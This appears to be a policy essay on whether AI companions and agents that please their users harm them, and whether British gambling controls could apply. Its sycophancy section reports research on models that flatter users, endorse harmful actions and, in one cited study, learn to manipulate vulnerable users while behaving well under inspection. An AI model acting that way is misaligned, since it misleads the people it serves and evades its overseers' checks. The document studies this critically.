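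Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets lower than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection was angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own tests had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. (Experiments on feeds without profiling come up later, with the right to switch personalisation off.)

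People's answers to such questions can be unreliable. They lose nothing by saying they want less outrage and more science, and they may say it because they are ashamed of what they enjoy. The phone experiment is less open to this objection because its participants backed their answers with money and real restrictions, while the Twitter users had nothing at stake.

But Milli and colleagues found that users' choices were less high-minded than one would expect if shame had dictated their answers. When they re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each user said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This isn't conclusive, since contempt for the other party may be respectable among a user's friends, and the pool of tweets was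 small. Still, it suggests that people can want something divisive on reflection as well as on impulse. A provider that trained an agent on Ruth's most considered ratings might get one that takes her side against her sister even more reliably.

### Two users and four rules

A later harm is an internality only if the person did not consider it when choosing. If a man orders a third whisky expecting a headache and thinks the drink is worth it, the headache is not an internality. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents per hour of overuse.

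A legislator trying to prevent this loss must write one rule that covers both people who overuse a product and people who don't. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed a test for such rules, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if it helps people who would otherwise decide badly and does little or no harm to people who decide well. They offered the test to both supporters and opponents of regulation, and applied it to retirement saving, consumer protection and family law.

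Omar and Dana are two invented users of a companion agent. For both, the first hour of an evening's conversation is worth $7, the second $5, the third $2 and the fourth $1, and further time is worth nothing. Each hour also costs them $3 the next day, in lost sleep and undone chores. Omar takes this into account, stops after two hours and comes out $6 ahead. Dana plans every morning to do the same, but at night she forgets about the next day and stays for four hours. She comes out $3 ahead and regrets the last two hours.

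The table shows how four rules would change each person's evening, compared with having no rule.

| Rule | Omar | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the agent | Loses $6 | Loses $3 |
| Charge of $3 an hour, with the revenue shared equally | Loses $0.50 | Gains $1.50 |
| Limit that users may set for themselves each morning | No change | Gains $3 if she sets it and it holds |
| Two-hour default that users can switch off from the next day | Loses perhaps $0.10 in nuisance | Gains $3 if she leaves it on |

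The ban harms even Dana, because the product still benefits her overall despite her overuse. If each hour cost her $4 the next day, her evenings would leave her $1 worse off, and a ban would prevent that loss. But an effective two-hour limit would gain her $5. A ban therefore makes sense for her only if the product harms her overall and gentler rules fail.

The charge makes Dana feel the next day's harm while she is still talking, so she stops after two hours. Omar had already taken that harm into account, so he now counts it twice and gives up his second hour, which was worth having. If the government kept the revenue, both would be worse off than with no rule. Setting aside who receives the money, the charge leaves Omar $2 worse off and Dana $3 better off, so it does more good than harm only if over 40% of users are like Dana. The default does more good than harm if about one user in thirty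 is like her and leaves it on.

The self-chosen limit does not burden Omar, but it depends on Dana knowing her own weakness. Participants in the phone experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. Most platforms and devices already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because they sit deep in settings menus. Users can also override most built-in limits immediately. In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to limits they could extend immediately, limits they could extend after two, five or twenty minutes, or limits they could not extend at all. A short wait may be enough if the temptation passes quickly, though Allcott and colleagues consider the right amount of friction an open question.

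A default also applies on nights when Dana is sure she will stop on time, so it seems to me the best of the four rules for these two users. It does less for Ruth, who doesn't regret her evenings and would probably switch off a two-hour limit on the first day.

### Regret and harm

Dana's case also shows why regret does not prove that a product harms someone overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The group that received payments cut back, but its index of well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The researchers found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, although they measured at most six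 weeks of reduced use.

People may also be wrong to regret a choice. A woman who planned to be in bed by ten but stayed up until one laughing with an old friend may regret it the next morning, and still have spent the evening well. Economists who treat her plan as what she really wanted are making an assumption, which is open to Sugden's objection that they are inventing a true preference. Minimising regret would also be a poor goal for a regulator because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a user who never opens the app has no regretted use.

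It may be more useful to ask about particular features. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would keep if they chose in advance from features that they use in the moment but would rather not have. Both kinds increase the time people spend, but only the second works against the user's own plan. A researcher could ask Dana in the morning whether she wants her agent to suggest another topic when she says goodnight.

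### From feeds to assistants

All three studies concern social media, and their numbers may not hold for assistants. A feed supplies the next item automatically, whereas Ruth has to type something. Kleinberg and his co-authors present a second version of their model, in which the user picks each new item from a set of suggestions. They assume that having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but that a tempting preview can set it off again. An agent that ends every reply with an inviting question offers something like a preview.

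They also compare platforms to a party host who could engineer each chip to make a guest eat as much as possible. An agent that writes every sentence for one reader is more like that host than a feed is, because a feed has to choose among posts that other people wrote.

Time spent with an agent is also harder to interpret. Ruth might spend three hours with hers because she can't stop, or because she is doing her tax return. The 2020 finding that 31% of phone app use was overuse therefore doesn't show that the same share of her agent use is.

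The method would transfer to AI agents more easily than the numbers would. Researchers could pay people to use their agents less, offer them limits that start the next day, and see who accepts. This would identify people like Dana, but not Ruth, who would decline.

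## What harm comes from AI systems that please their users?

Researchers have begun to test the assumption in Ruth's case that pleasant AI systems leave their users worse off. They have shown fairly clearly that people prefer systems that flatter them and that flattery affects users' judgment in the short term. The evidence on loneliness is mixed, and no trial has lasted nearly as long as Ruth's year.

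In *We need to prepare for "addictive intelligence"* (2024), MIT researchers Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn argued that people worry too much about AI turning against them and too little about finding it hard to resist. Most of the relevant experiments are more recent.

### How approval becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and its developers then train it to give answers that people like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. Developers collect people's judgments of different answers and use them to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then use the preference model's score as a reward, adjusting the first model until its answers score highly. Developers now also train on written principles and artificial examples,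 but human feedback is still central.

People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. A preference model trained on these choices then learns to reward agreement, even when the user is wrong. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a nearly universal habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and that 60% of people who see both answers choose the agreeable one. A standard preference model gives that answer a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and the strength of this penalty is a number, *β*. After training:

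- New odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/*β*)

The old odds are one to one, so if *β* is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to one. The model now agrees with mistaken users 98% of the time, even though four in ten people preferred the honest answer.

People also rate answers before they know how the advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to confront her boss can rate the answer within seconds, long before any confrontation. A developer who relies on ratings therefore sees only how users felt at the time, much as the platform in Kleinberg's model could see only how long its users stayed.

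### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Small tests before the release gave little warning because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

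OpenAI concluded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is one company's account of one mistake, but it matches what the theory predicts. The public noticed this flattery because it was crude, and milder flattery might have passed the same tests and stayed in the product.

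Later models still flatter people, at least on some subjects. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though it described these two subjects as exceptions (quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for a related trait, behaviour that seeks a relationship with the user, such as joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have lived through things. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, so this doesn't show that flattery has increased.

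### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on flattery, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the Reddit posters 51% of the time and endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time.

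People sided with none of the Reddit posters because the researchers had chosen only posts where the verdict went against the poster. The 47% covers only answers that explicitly took a side, which the typical model did for 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements.

The researchers then tested how flattery affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half used a version instructed to treat their conduct as justified and morally acceptable, and the rest used one with the opposite instructions. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the flattering version ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again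 13% higher.

In another experiment, 801 people read a reply about an imagined dispute. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. If this holds more widely, requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would do little to reduce the influence of sycophancy. A warmer, more human tone also made no difference to how people judged the dispute.

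The weakest part of this work is the comparison. Participants whose chatbot didn't flatter them were told they were in the wrong, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to that criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare flattery with neutral answers, in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the flattered group did not blame the other person more, and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two teams measured different things, so these results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that flattery alone may have a smaller effect than the first experiments imply. Cheng and colleagues also did not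 check whether anyone went on to apologise.

### The conversations that users rate highly

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could give the user false beliefs, or if she lets the AI make moral judgments or decisions that depend on her values for her.

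Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might confirm a delusion, for example, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But at that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

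The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Training on these ratings would therefore risk encouraging such conversations. Even a preference model whose training rewarded honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

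A high rating doesn't show that a conversation did harm. Sharma and colleagues concede that some people may like to defer to an adviser, and a patient who follows her doctor's advice does much the same. People who rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

In a small number of conversations, the harm was visible. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it and saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters. Most of these users expressed no regret because they still believed the theories. A regulator who relied on complaints would hear from users who regretted their messages, but almost never from those who still believed the theories.

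Training on approval could also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that any company's product behaves this way. If one did, an inspector posing as an ordinary customer would probably find nothing wrong.

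### What several weeks of use do

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who together exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means relying on a system for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces human relationships.

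People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. The randomised comparisons had mixed results. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but much of the benefit disappeared among heavy users. Conversations on personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent.

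Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, by adjusting the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it act more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They assigned different versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

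Participants enjoyed the warmer versions less over time but became more attached to them. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting their AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

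This is some of the best evidence that how much people want to use an AI can diverge from how much they get out of it. If people keep returning to something they enjoy less and less, their choice is a poor guide to their welfare. But the classification is based on trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks, and it isn't a diagnosis of addiction. It also doesn't describe Ruth, who still gives her agent five stars.

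The trial found no effect of relationship-seeking behaviour on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not last. Those who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The researchers suspect that the emotional conversations took up time people could have used better, rather than harming them directly.

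Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar trial of flattery over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. At the end, the flattering group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people and their mood was no worse, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

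That effect is small, and the researchers designed the topics around questionable choices, where flattery is most likely to matter. But the effect did not depend on participants having few friends or an agreeable personality. If flattery mainly affected unusually vulnerable people, participants with few friends would probably have shown a larger effect.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of personality will probably not be enough. A setting that makes an agent argue more with its user might help some people, but Ruth would be unlikely to switch it on.

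### Loneliness with and without AI

AI companions can also do people good. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review for the maker of a wellbeing app, reports that in experiments a short session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. This benefit to people with nobody to ring at night should count in any assessment of restrictions. The short-term relief also helps explain why short trials and long surveys can seem to disagree.

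Over longer periods, heavier use tends to go with more loneliness. Moen describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Loneliness may therefore be both a cause and an effect of heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Those who had kept up intense or intimate use reported lower well-being, and seeing fewer people in person statistically explained most of the link. But users were not randomly assigned to these habits, so the habits may not have caused the lower well-being. Nearly two thirds of the users also dropped out, and those who remained may not be typical.

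Young people show a similar pattern. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reported on a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but a single survey can't establish whether the AI made them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

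In the most informative trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people stop using AI. They used much the same method as Allcott and colleagues, who had paid people to use social media less. Zhao and Wang's team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and installed browser software that blocked over thirty AI services. About half the participants gave up AI for two weeks, and the control group gave it up for one day.

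The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group, and was still less lonely two weeks after it could use AI again. Its members also met more people in person. They did not feel happier or more satisfied with life, and they worked about as many hours as before.

Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A useful assistant may therefore make people lonelier because they no longer need to ask others for help. Eliminating sycophancy would not prevent this. Ruth may have called her sister less often because her agent answered questions about boilers and bus times.

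This trial has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone as attached to her agent as Ruth is. Such people might benefit more from a break, or suffer more from it.

Nobody knows how many people are harmed by AI systems that please their users, partly because surveys and usage records differ widely on how common AI companionship is. A third of the British adults in Kirk's trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so every day. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social involvement with AI. Yet in an analysis of 1.1 million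 ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. These figures are compatible if many people seek company from AI occasionally and a few do so constantly. Most of the British users had used general assistants, not apps sold as companions.

### What a slot machine or a feed cannot do

A slot machine can't answer the person playing it, whereas a chatbot responds to whatever the user has just written. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting beliefs, the user typically sought reassurance, the AI supplied it, and the user then built a larger claim on top. Most of these conversations escalated. A feed can show a frightened man endless videos about surveillance, but it can't look at his account of yesterday's phone call and confirm that his brother is one of the spies. (Some companion apps also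 use conversation to resist a goodbye.)

Kirk and colleagues tested whether memory makes users more attached to a chatbot by giving only some participants one that could draw on their earlier conversations. Those participants clearly noticed the memory and came to see the AI as slightly more of a friend, but it had no effect on how much they liked the AI and little on most of the other outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues found their effects with chatbots that had no memory. On this evidence, a rule that limits memory, such as the default for minors in the proposed KIDS Act, may do less than its drafters hope. But the trials lasted only weeks, and memory could matter more to someone like Ruth, whose agent can draw on a year of her life.

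An agent can also adjust its opinions and manner to suit one person. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent evidence that personalisation may make models more sycophantic. They also suggest that an agent with access to a user's emails and documents could make them feel understood with hardly any effort from them, even if it never flattered them. In that case, a regulator who measured only how often an agent agreed with its users would miss much of its appeal.

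Researchers know least about agents that act for people. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages had to copy and send them themselves, which gave them a moment to reconsider. An agent with access to Ruth's account could send her sister an angry message as soon as Ruth approved the idea, or order a coat because she sounded pleased with it. The flattery and friendship trials used chatbots that could only talk, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent designed to please its user would cause a purchase or a quarrel.

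## Would gambling controls work on AI agents?

In Great Britain, adults may gamble only with licensed firms. The government uses the licence to decide how fast customers can lose money, which customers a firm must check on, and which it must turn away. Norway also limits how much a customer can lose in a month.

These controls rely on the gambling firm knowing exactly how much each customer has lost to it. Ruth's provider knows what she pays for her subscription and what her agent buys for her. But if using the agent also leads her to spend fewer evenings with her sister, or to stop testing her opinions on other people, those losses won't appear in anyone's accounts.

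### The licence

Under the Gambling Act 2005, a firm commits an offence if it offers gambling without a licence or breaks the licence's terms. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, writes a code of practice, and operators must follow the code's social responsibility rules as a condition of their licences, according to the Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025). Betfair has needed a British licence since November 2014, although it is registered abroad. The Commission can act against a firm that breaks these rules even if no customer has complained, which would help customers like Ruth, who are content and so unlikely to complain.

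A legislator could license AI companions in the same way, but would struggle to define who needs a licence. A bet is fairly easy to recognise because someone stakes money on an uncertain result, although loot boxes make this harder. But a general assistant becomes a companion when a lonely person starts treating it as one. Most of the British adults in Kirk's trial who had used AI for company had used general assistants, so licensing only companion apps would miss most of this use. Licensing every chatbot would cover a large part of the software industry.

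### Capping the stake

In April 2019, the UK government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic gaming machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Between 2018/19 and 2021/22, the amount customers lost on machines in betting shops fell by £763 million, or 42%, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. The pandemic closed betting shops for part of that period, so the cut doesn't explain the whole fall. The figures also don't show whether fewer people came to harm, or how much customers lost elsewhere instead.

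Online slots had no statutory stake limit until 2025. The Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* gives a maximum of £5 a spin from 9 April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. In *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain*, the government justified the lower limit with evidence that young adults suffer more gambling harm and may tolerate more risk.

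Slot players have lost more money since then. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) puts their losses at £773 million between January and March 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but sessions rose by 18%. Active accounts rose by only 6%, so the average account lost nearly 6% more. Some operators had changed how they measure session length, which makes the session figures less reliable but doesn't affect total losses.

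This doesn't prove that the limit failed. Players lost about 3p per spin on average. If we assume that a slot game keeps 5% of what people stake, the average stake was about 60p, which a £5 limit wouldn't affect. The limit may have made a big difference to someone who used to stake £50, but averages can't show that.

The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating the limits and several other reforms. The Commission promised a report by the end of 2026 but warned that the report would not establish the reforms' overall effect (Sutcliffe 2026, *Evaluation update*).

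Survey results are also inconclusive. A score of eight or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire, counts as problem gambling. According to SBC News (2026), the share of adults with such a score fell from 2.7% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025, while the share at moderate risk rose from 3.1% to 3.5%. The combined share barely changed.

A stake cap slows losses without limiting their total. Betting-shop machines still take an average of £12.48 per session, over three times as much as online slots. The nearest equivalent for Ruth's conversations would be a cap on messages per hour, which would annoy her without making the agent less agreeable. A cap makes more sense for her shopping, where her provider could stop the agent from spending more than, say, £30 on any item until she confirmed the purchase the next day.

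### Hours, reliance and deference

A gambler who loses £50 at roulette and £50 on slots has lost £100, so the Commission can set a single threshold in pounds for both games. It would need a unit other than money to set a threshold for conversations with an AI agent.

The provider can count the hours Ruth spends with her agent, but it can't tell from a usage log whether she spent them on her tax return or on her grievances against her sister. A rule that treated all hours alike would restrict people who work with an agent all day, including disabled people who depend on one for ordinary tasks.

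Reliance is closer to what worries us, but it depends on what Ruth does without the agent. Her provider can see that she asked the agent which boiler to buy, but not whether she also asked her sister, or would have done so a year ago.

Deference might mean how often Ruth gives up her own view for the agent's. A provider could estimate this from her conversations, but a high score could equally mean that the agent was usually right. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when studying people who let Claude make decisions for them. And an agent that always agreed with Ruth would get a low score, because she would never have to change her mind.

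### Limits set in advance

A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into a gambling account over a day, week or month, and the customer usually chooses the amount. According to AlienWP, British operators had until 30 September 2026 to start offering limits that ignore winnings. Suppose a customer sets a limit of £100 a month, pays in £100, then wins and withdraws £300. If the operator subtracts withdrawals from deposits, she can pay in another £300 that month, but under the new rules she has to wait until the month ends.

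Many people accept such limits when someone suggests them. More than a million players set a deposit limit over a decade of annual Safer Gambling Week campaigns (Evans, 2026, *More than one million UK players set deposit limits*). But setting a limit doesn't necessarily reduce losses. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring prompted some of an operator's Finnish slot players to set a deposit limit of any size. The prompted players were more likely to set limits, but over the next 90 days they lost as much as players who received no prompt. A likely reason is that people can choose limits too high to affect them. Limits did reduce phone use in Allcott's experiment, where researchers helped people choose them.

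In 2016 Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, introduced a ceiling on each customer's losses of 20,000 kroner a month, very roughly £1,500. Customers could choose a lower limit but not a higher one. The company has a monopoly on most legal gambling in Norway, and its customers play through personal accounts, so it can add up what each of them loses across its games. The ceiling restricts what people can lose to Norsk Tipping, but its effect on their total losses depends on what they lose to foreign websites. Britain couldn't simply copy it, because a customer who reached the ceiling at one firm could open an account with another.

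Limits set in advance carry over almost unchanged from gambling to agents that spend money. Ruth could set a monthly limit on her agent's purchases, with a wait of a few days before she could raise it. Her bank might enforce the limit. British banks already let customers block gambling payments, and Gamstop (2026) explains that most of them wait 48 or 72 hours before lifting a block. The banks recognise these payments by a code that identifies the merchant's trade. But the code for a coat would be the same whether Ruth or her agent bought it, so payments made by agents would need their own label.

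Time limits carry over less well to AI agents. Dana, who plans each morning to stop after two hours, would benefit if her provider held her to that limit. (Some AI companion laws require reminders instead.) A Norwegian-style cap on everyone's hours would treat her, Omar and a person writing a novel with an agent's help alike. Neither a voluntary nor a compulsory limit would make the agent disagree with Ruth during the hours she was still allowed.

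### Asking to be shut out

GAMSTOP is the British self-exclusion scheme for online gambling. A person registers once for six months, one year or five years, and every licensed gambling website must then refuse her business. She can't cancel early. In July 2026, GAMSTOP reported that 614,738 people were on the register, over half of them for five years, and that registrations in the first half of the year were up 16%.

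The research company Ipsos evaluated the scheme in 2024 and found that 75% of users had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). These figures are encouraging, but they are self-reported. People who register have already decided to do something about their gambling, and some of them would have succeeded without the scheme.

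Evidence from Sweden is less encouraging. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* examined the records of patients at a regional treatment unit. Most had used Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion scheme, and many had gambled anyway. But people for whom self-exclusion works are less likely to need treatment, so a study of patients will mostly find people for whom it failed.

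To copy GAMSTOP for AI agents, a government would need every provider to check its users' identities against a shared register. Online casinos already have to know who their customers are, but many chatbot providers don't, so excluding the few people who asked for it would require everyone else to identify themselves too. The register's owners would also have to guard it, because it would list people who had admitted that they could not stop talking to a chatbot.

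Self-exclusion also has to leave people able to carry on with their daily lives. Giving up online casinos takes away nothing a person needs for work, but someone who gives up AI may lose software her employer expects her to use. A self-exclusion register could more reasonably cover dedicated companion apps, and general providers could offer to exclude a person only from personal conversation. These providers would then have to distinguish a request for help with a letter to a sister from a request for sympathy about her, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

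Blocking software on a person's own devices, such as the browser tool in Zhao's trial, works without a national register. GamCare, a gambling support charity, already encourages people to combine such software with GAMSTOP and a helpline, and its *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses that combination. A determined user can switch to another device, but someone who only wants to abstain for the evening may not bother.

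Ruth would use none of these controls. Gamblers have bad nights that prompt them to self-exclude. Gamstop noticed that registrations during the 2026 World Cup fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. An evening with an agreeable agent rarely ends in anything as clear as a lost bet. Self-exclusion would probably help people like Dana, who already regret their use, and a few others after a crisis.

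### Calvert v William Hill

Graham Calvert, a compulsive gambler, started betting by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill in May 2006. The next month he asked the company to bar him from telephone betting for six months, and it agreed (New Law Journal, *Law reports*, 2009). The company never put the ban into effect because of a failure in its internal systems (Litigation Letter, *Gambling debts*), and he went on to lose about £2 million.

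He sued for negligence. The High Court held that William Hill was not liable merely because it knew he was a problem gambler, but that once it had promised to exclude him, it had to take reasonable care to do so (Inner Temple Library, *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, 2008). The company had broken this duty, but Calvert still lost because the judge found that he would have ruined himself anyway (Olswang, *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*). The Court of Appeal agreed. It said that William Hill had promised only to stop him betting with the company, not to stop him gambling altogether, and that he would probably have placed ruinous bets with other bookmakers (Inner Temple Library, appeal summary).

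A court measures such a loss by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. Calvert lost about £2 million, but if he would have lost the same amount elsewhere, William Hill's mistake cost him nothing. This reasoning is standard, but it means that the more severe a gambler's addiction, and so the greater his need for exclusion, the easier it is for the bookmaker to argue that excluding him would have made no difference.

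Courts have not abandoned this reasoning. Lee Gibson lost over £1.4 million with Betfair between 2009 and 2019 and argued that it should have stopped him. The trial judge found that he would have gambled just as much elsewhere. In December 2025, the Court of Appeal rejected his claim because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. It declined to rule on causation.

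The court also rejected Gibson's argument that bets are void if the operator has broken its licence conditions, and said gambling debts are generally enforceable under the 2005 Act. Britain has therefore dropped the rule Dworkin mentioned, that a winner could not collect through the courts.

Suppose Dana asks her provider to lock her out for six months, the provider forgets, and she talks to the agent every night until she loses her job. The provider could argue that if it had locked her out, she would have downloaded a rival app the same evening. Dana would have a better answer than Calvert did, because a rival agent would not have known her, whereas one bookmaker's telephone line is much like another's. But the provider could cite Kirk's trial, in which a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it. Dana would also have to prove that she lost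 her job because of her nights with the agent, while nobody doubted that Calvert had lost his money by gambling.

Individual lawsuits may fail even when a provider has plainly done harm. Suppose a provider forgets to lock out 1,000 people as promised, and 700 of them would have gone to a rival if locked out. The mistake harmed the other 300. If nobody can tell which 300 they are, each claimant has a 30% chance of being one of them. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50%, so all 1,000 could lose. A regulator avoids this problem if it can fine the provider for breaking its promise, without proving what each user would have done otherwise.

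GAMSTOP may also have weakened the argument that defeated Calvert's claim, which was that he would have gambled elsewhere if his bookmaker had excluded him. Calvert asked only one bookmaker for help and could still bet with the others. Registering with GAMSTOP now blocks a person from every licensed gambling site, and most of the people Ipsos surveyed stopped gambling online. A judge today would therefore have less reason to assume that an excluded gambler would have gone elsewhere. A register shared by AI providers would have the same advantage.

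### Moving to unlicensed suppliers

About 8% of users of GAMSTOP, the self-exclusion register, have bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). Many of these operators advertise their sites as "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract people on the register.

In the wider population the figure is lower, with new research putting use of illegal sites at 1% (Halvorsen, 2026, *UKGC*). But the people who use them are often the ones the rules are meant to protect. The Commission found 3,426 payments to illegal operators in bank data that people had agreed to share (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). *UKGC Study* (2026), an article on Gambling.com, reports that 45% of people who had made such payments repeatedly scored eight or more on the problem gambling index.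 The share among adults in general is 2.4%.

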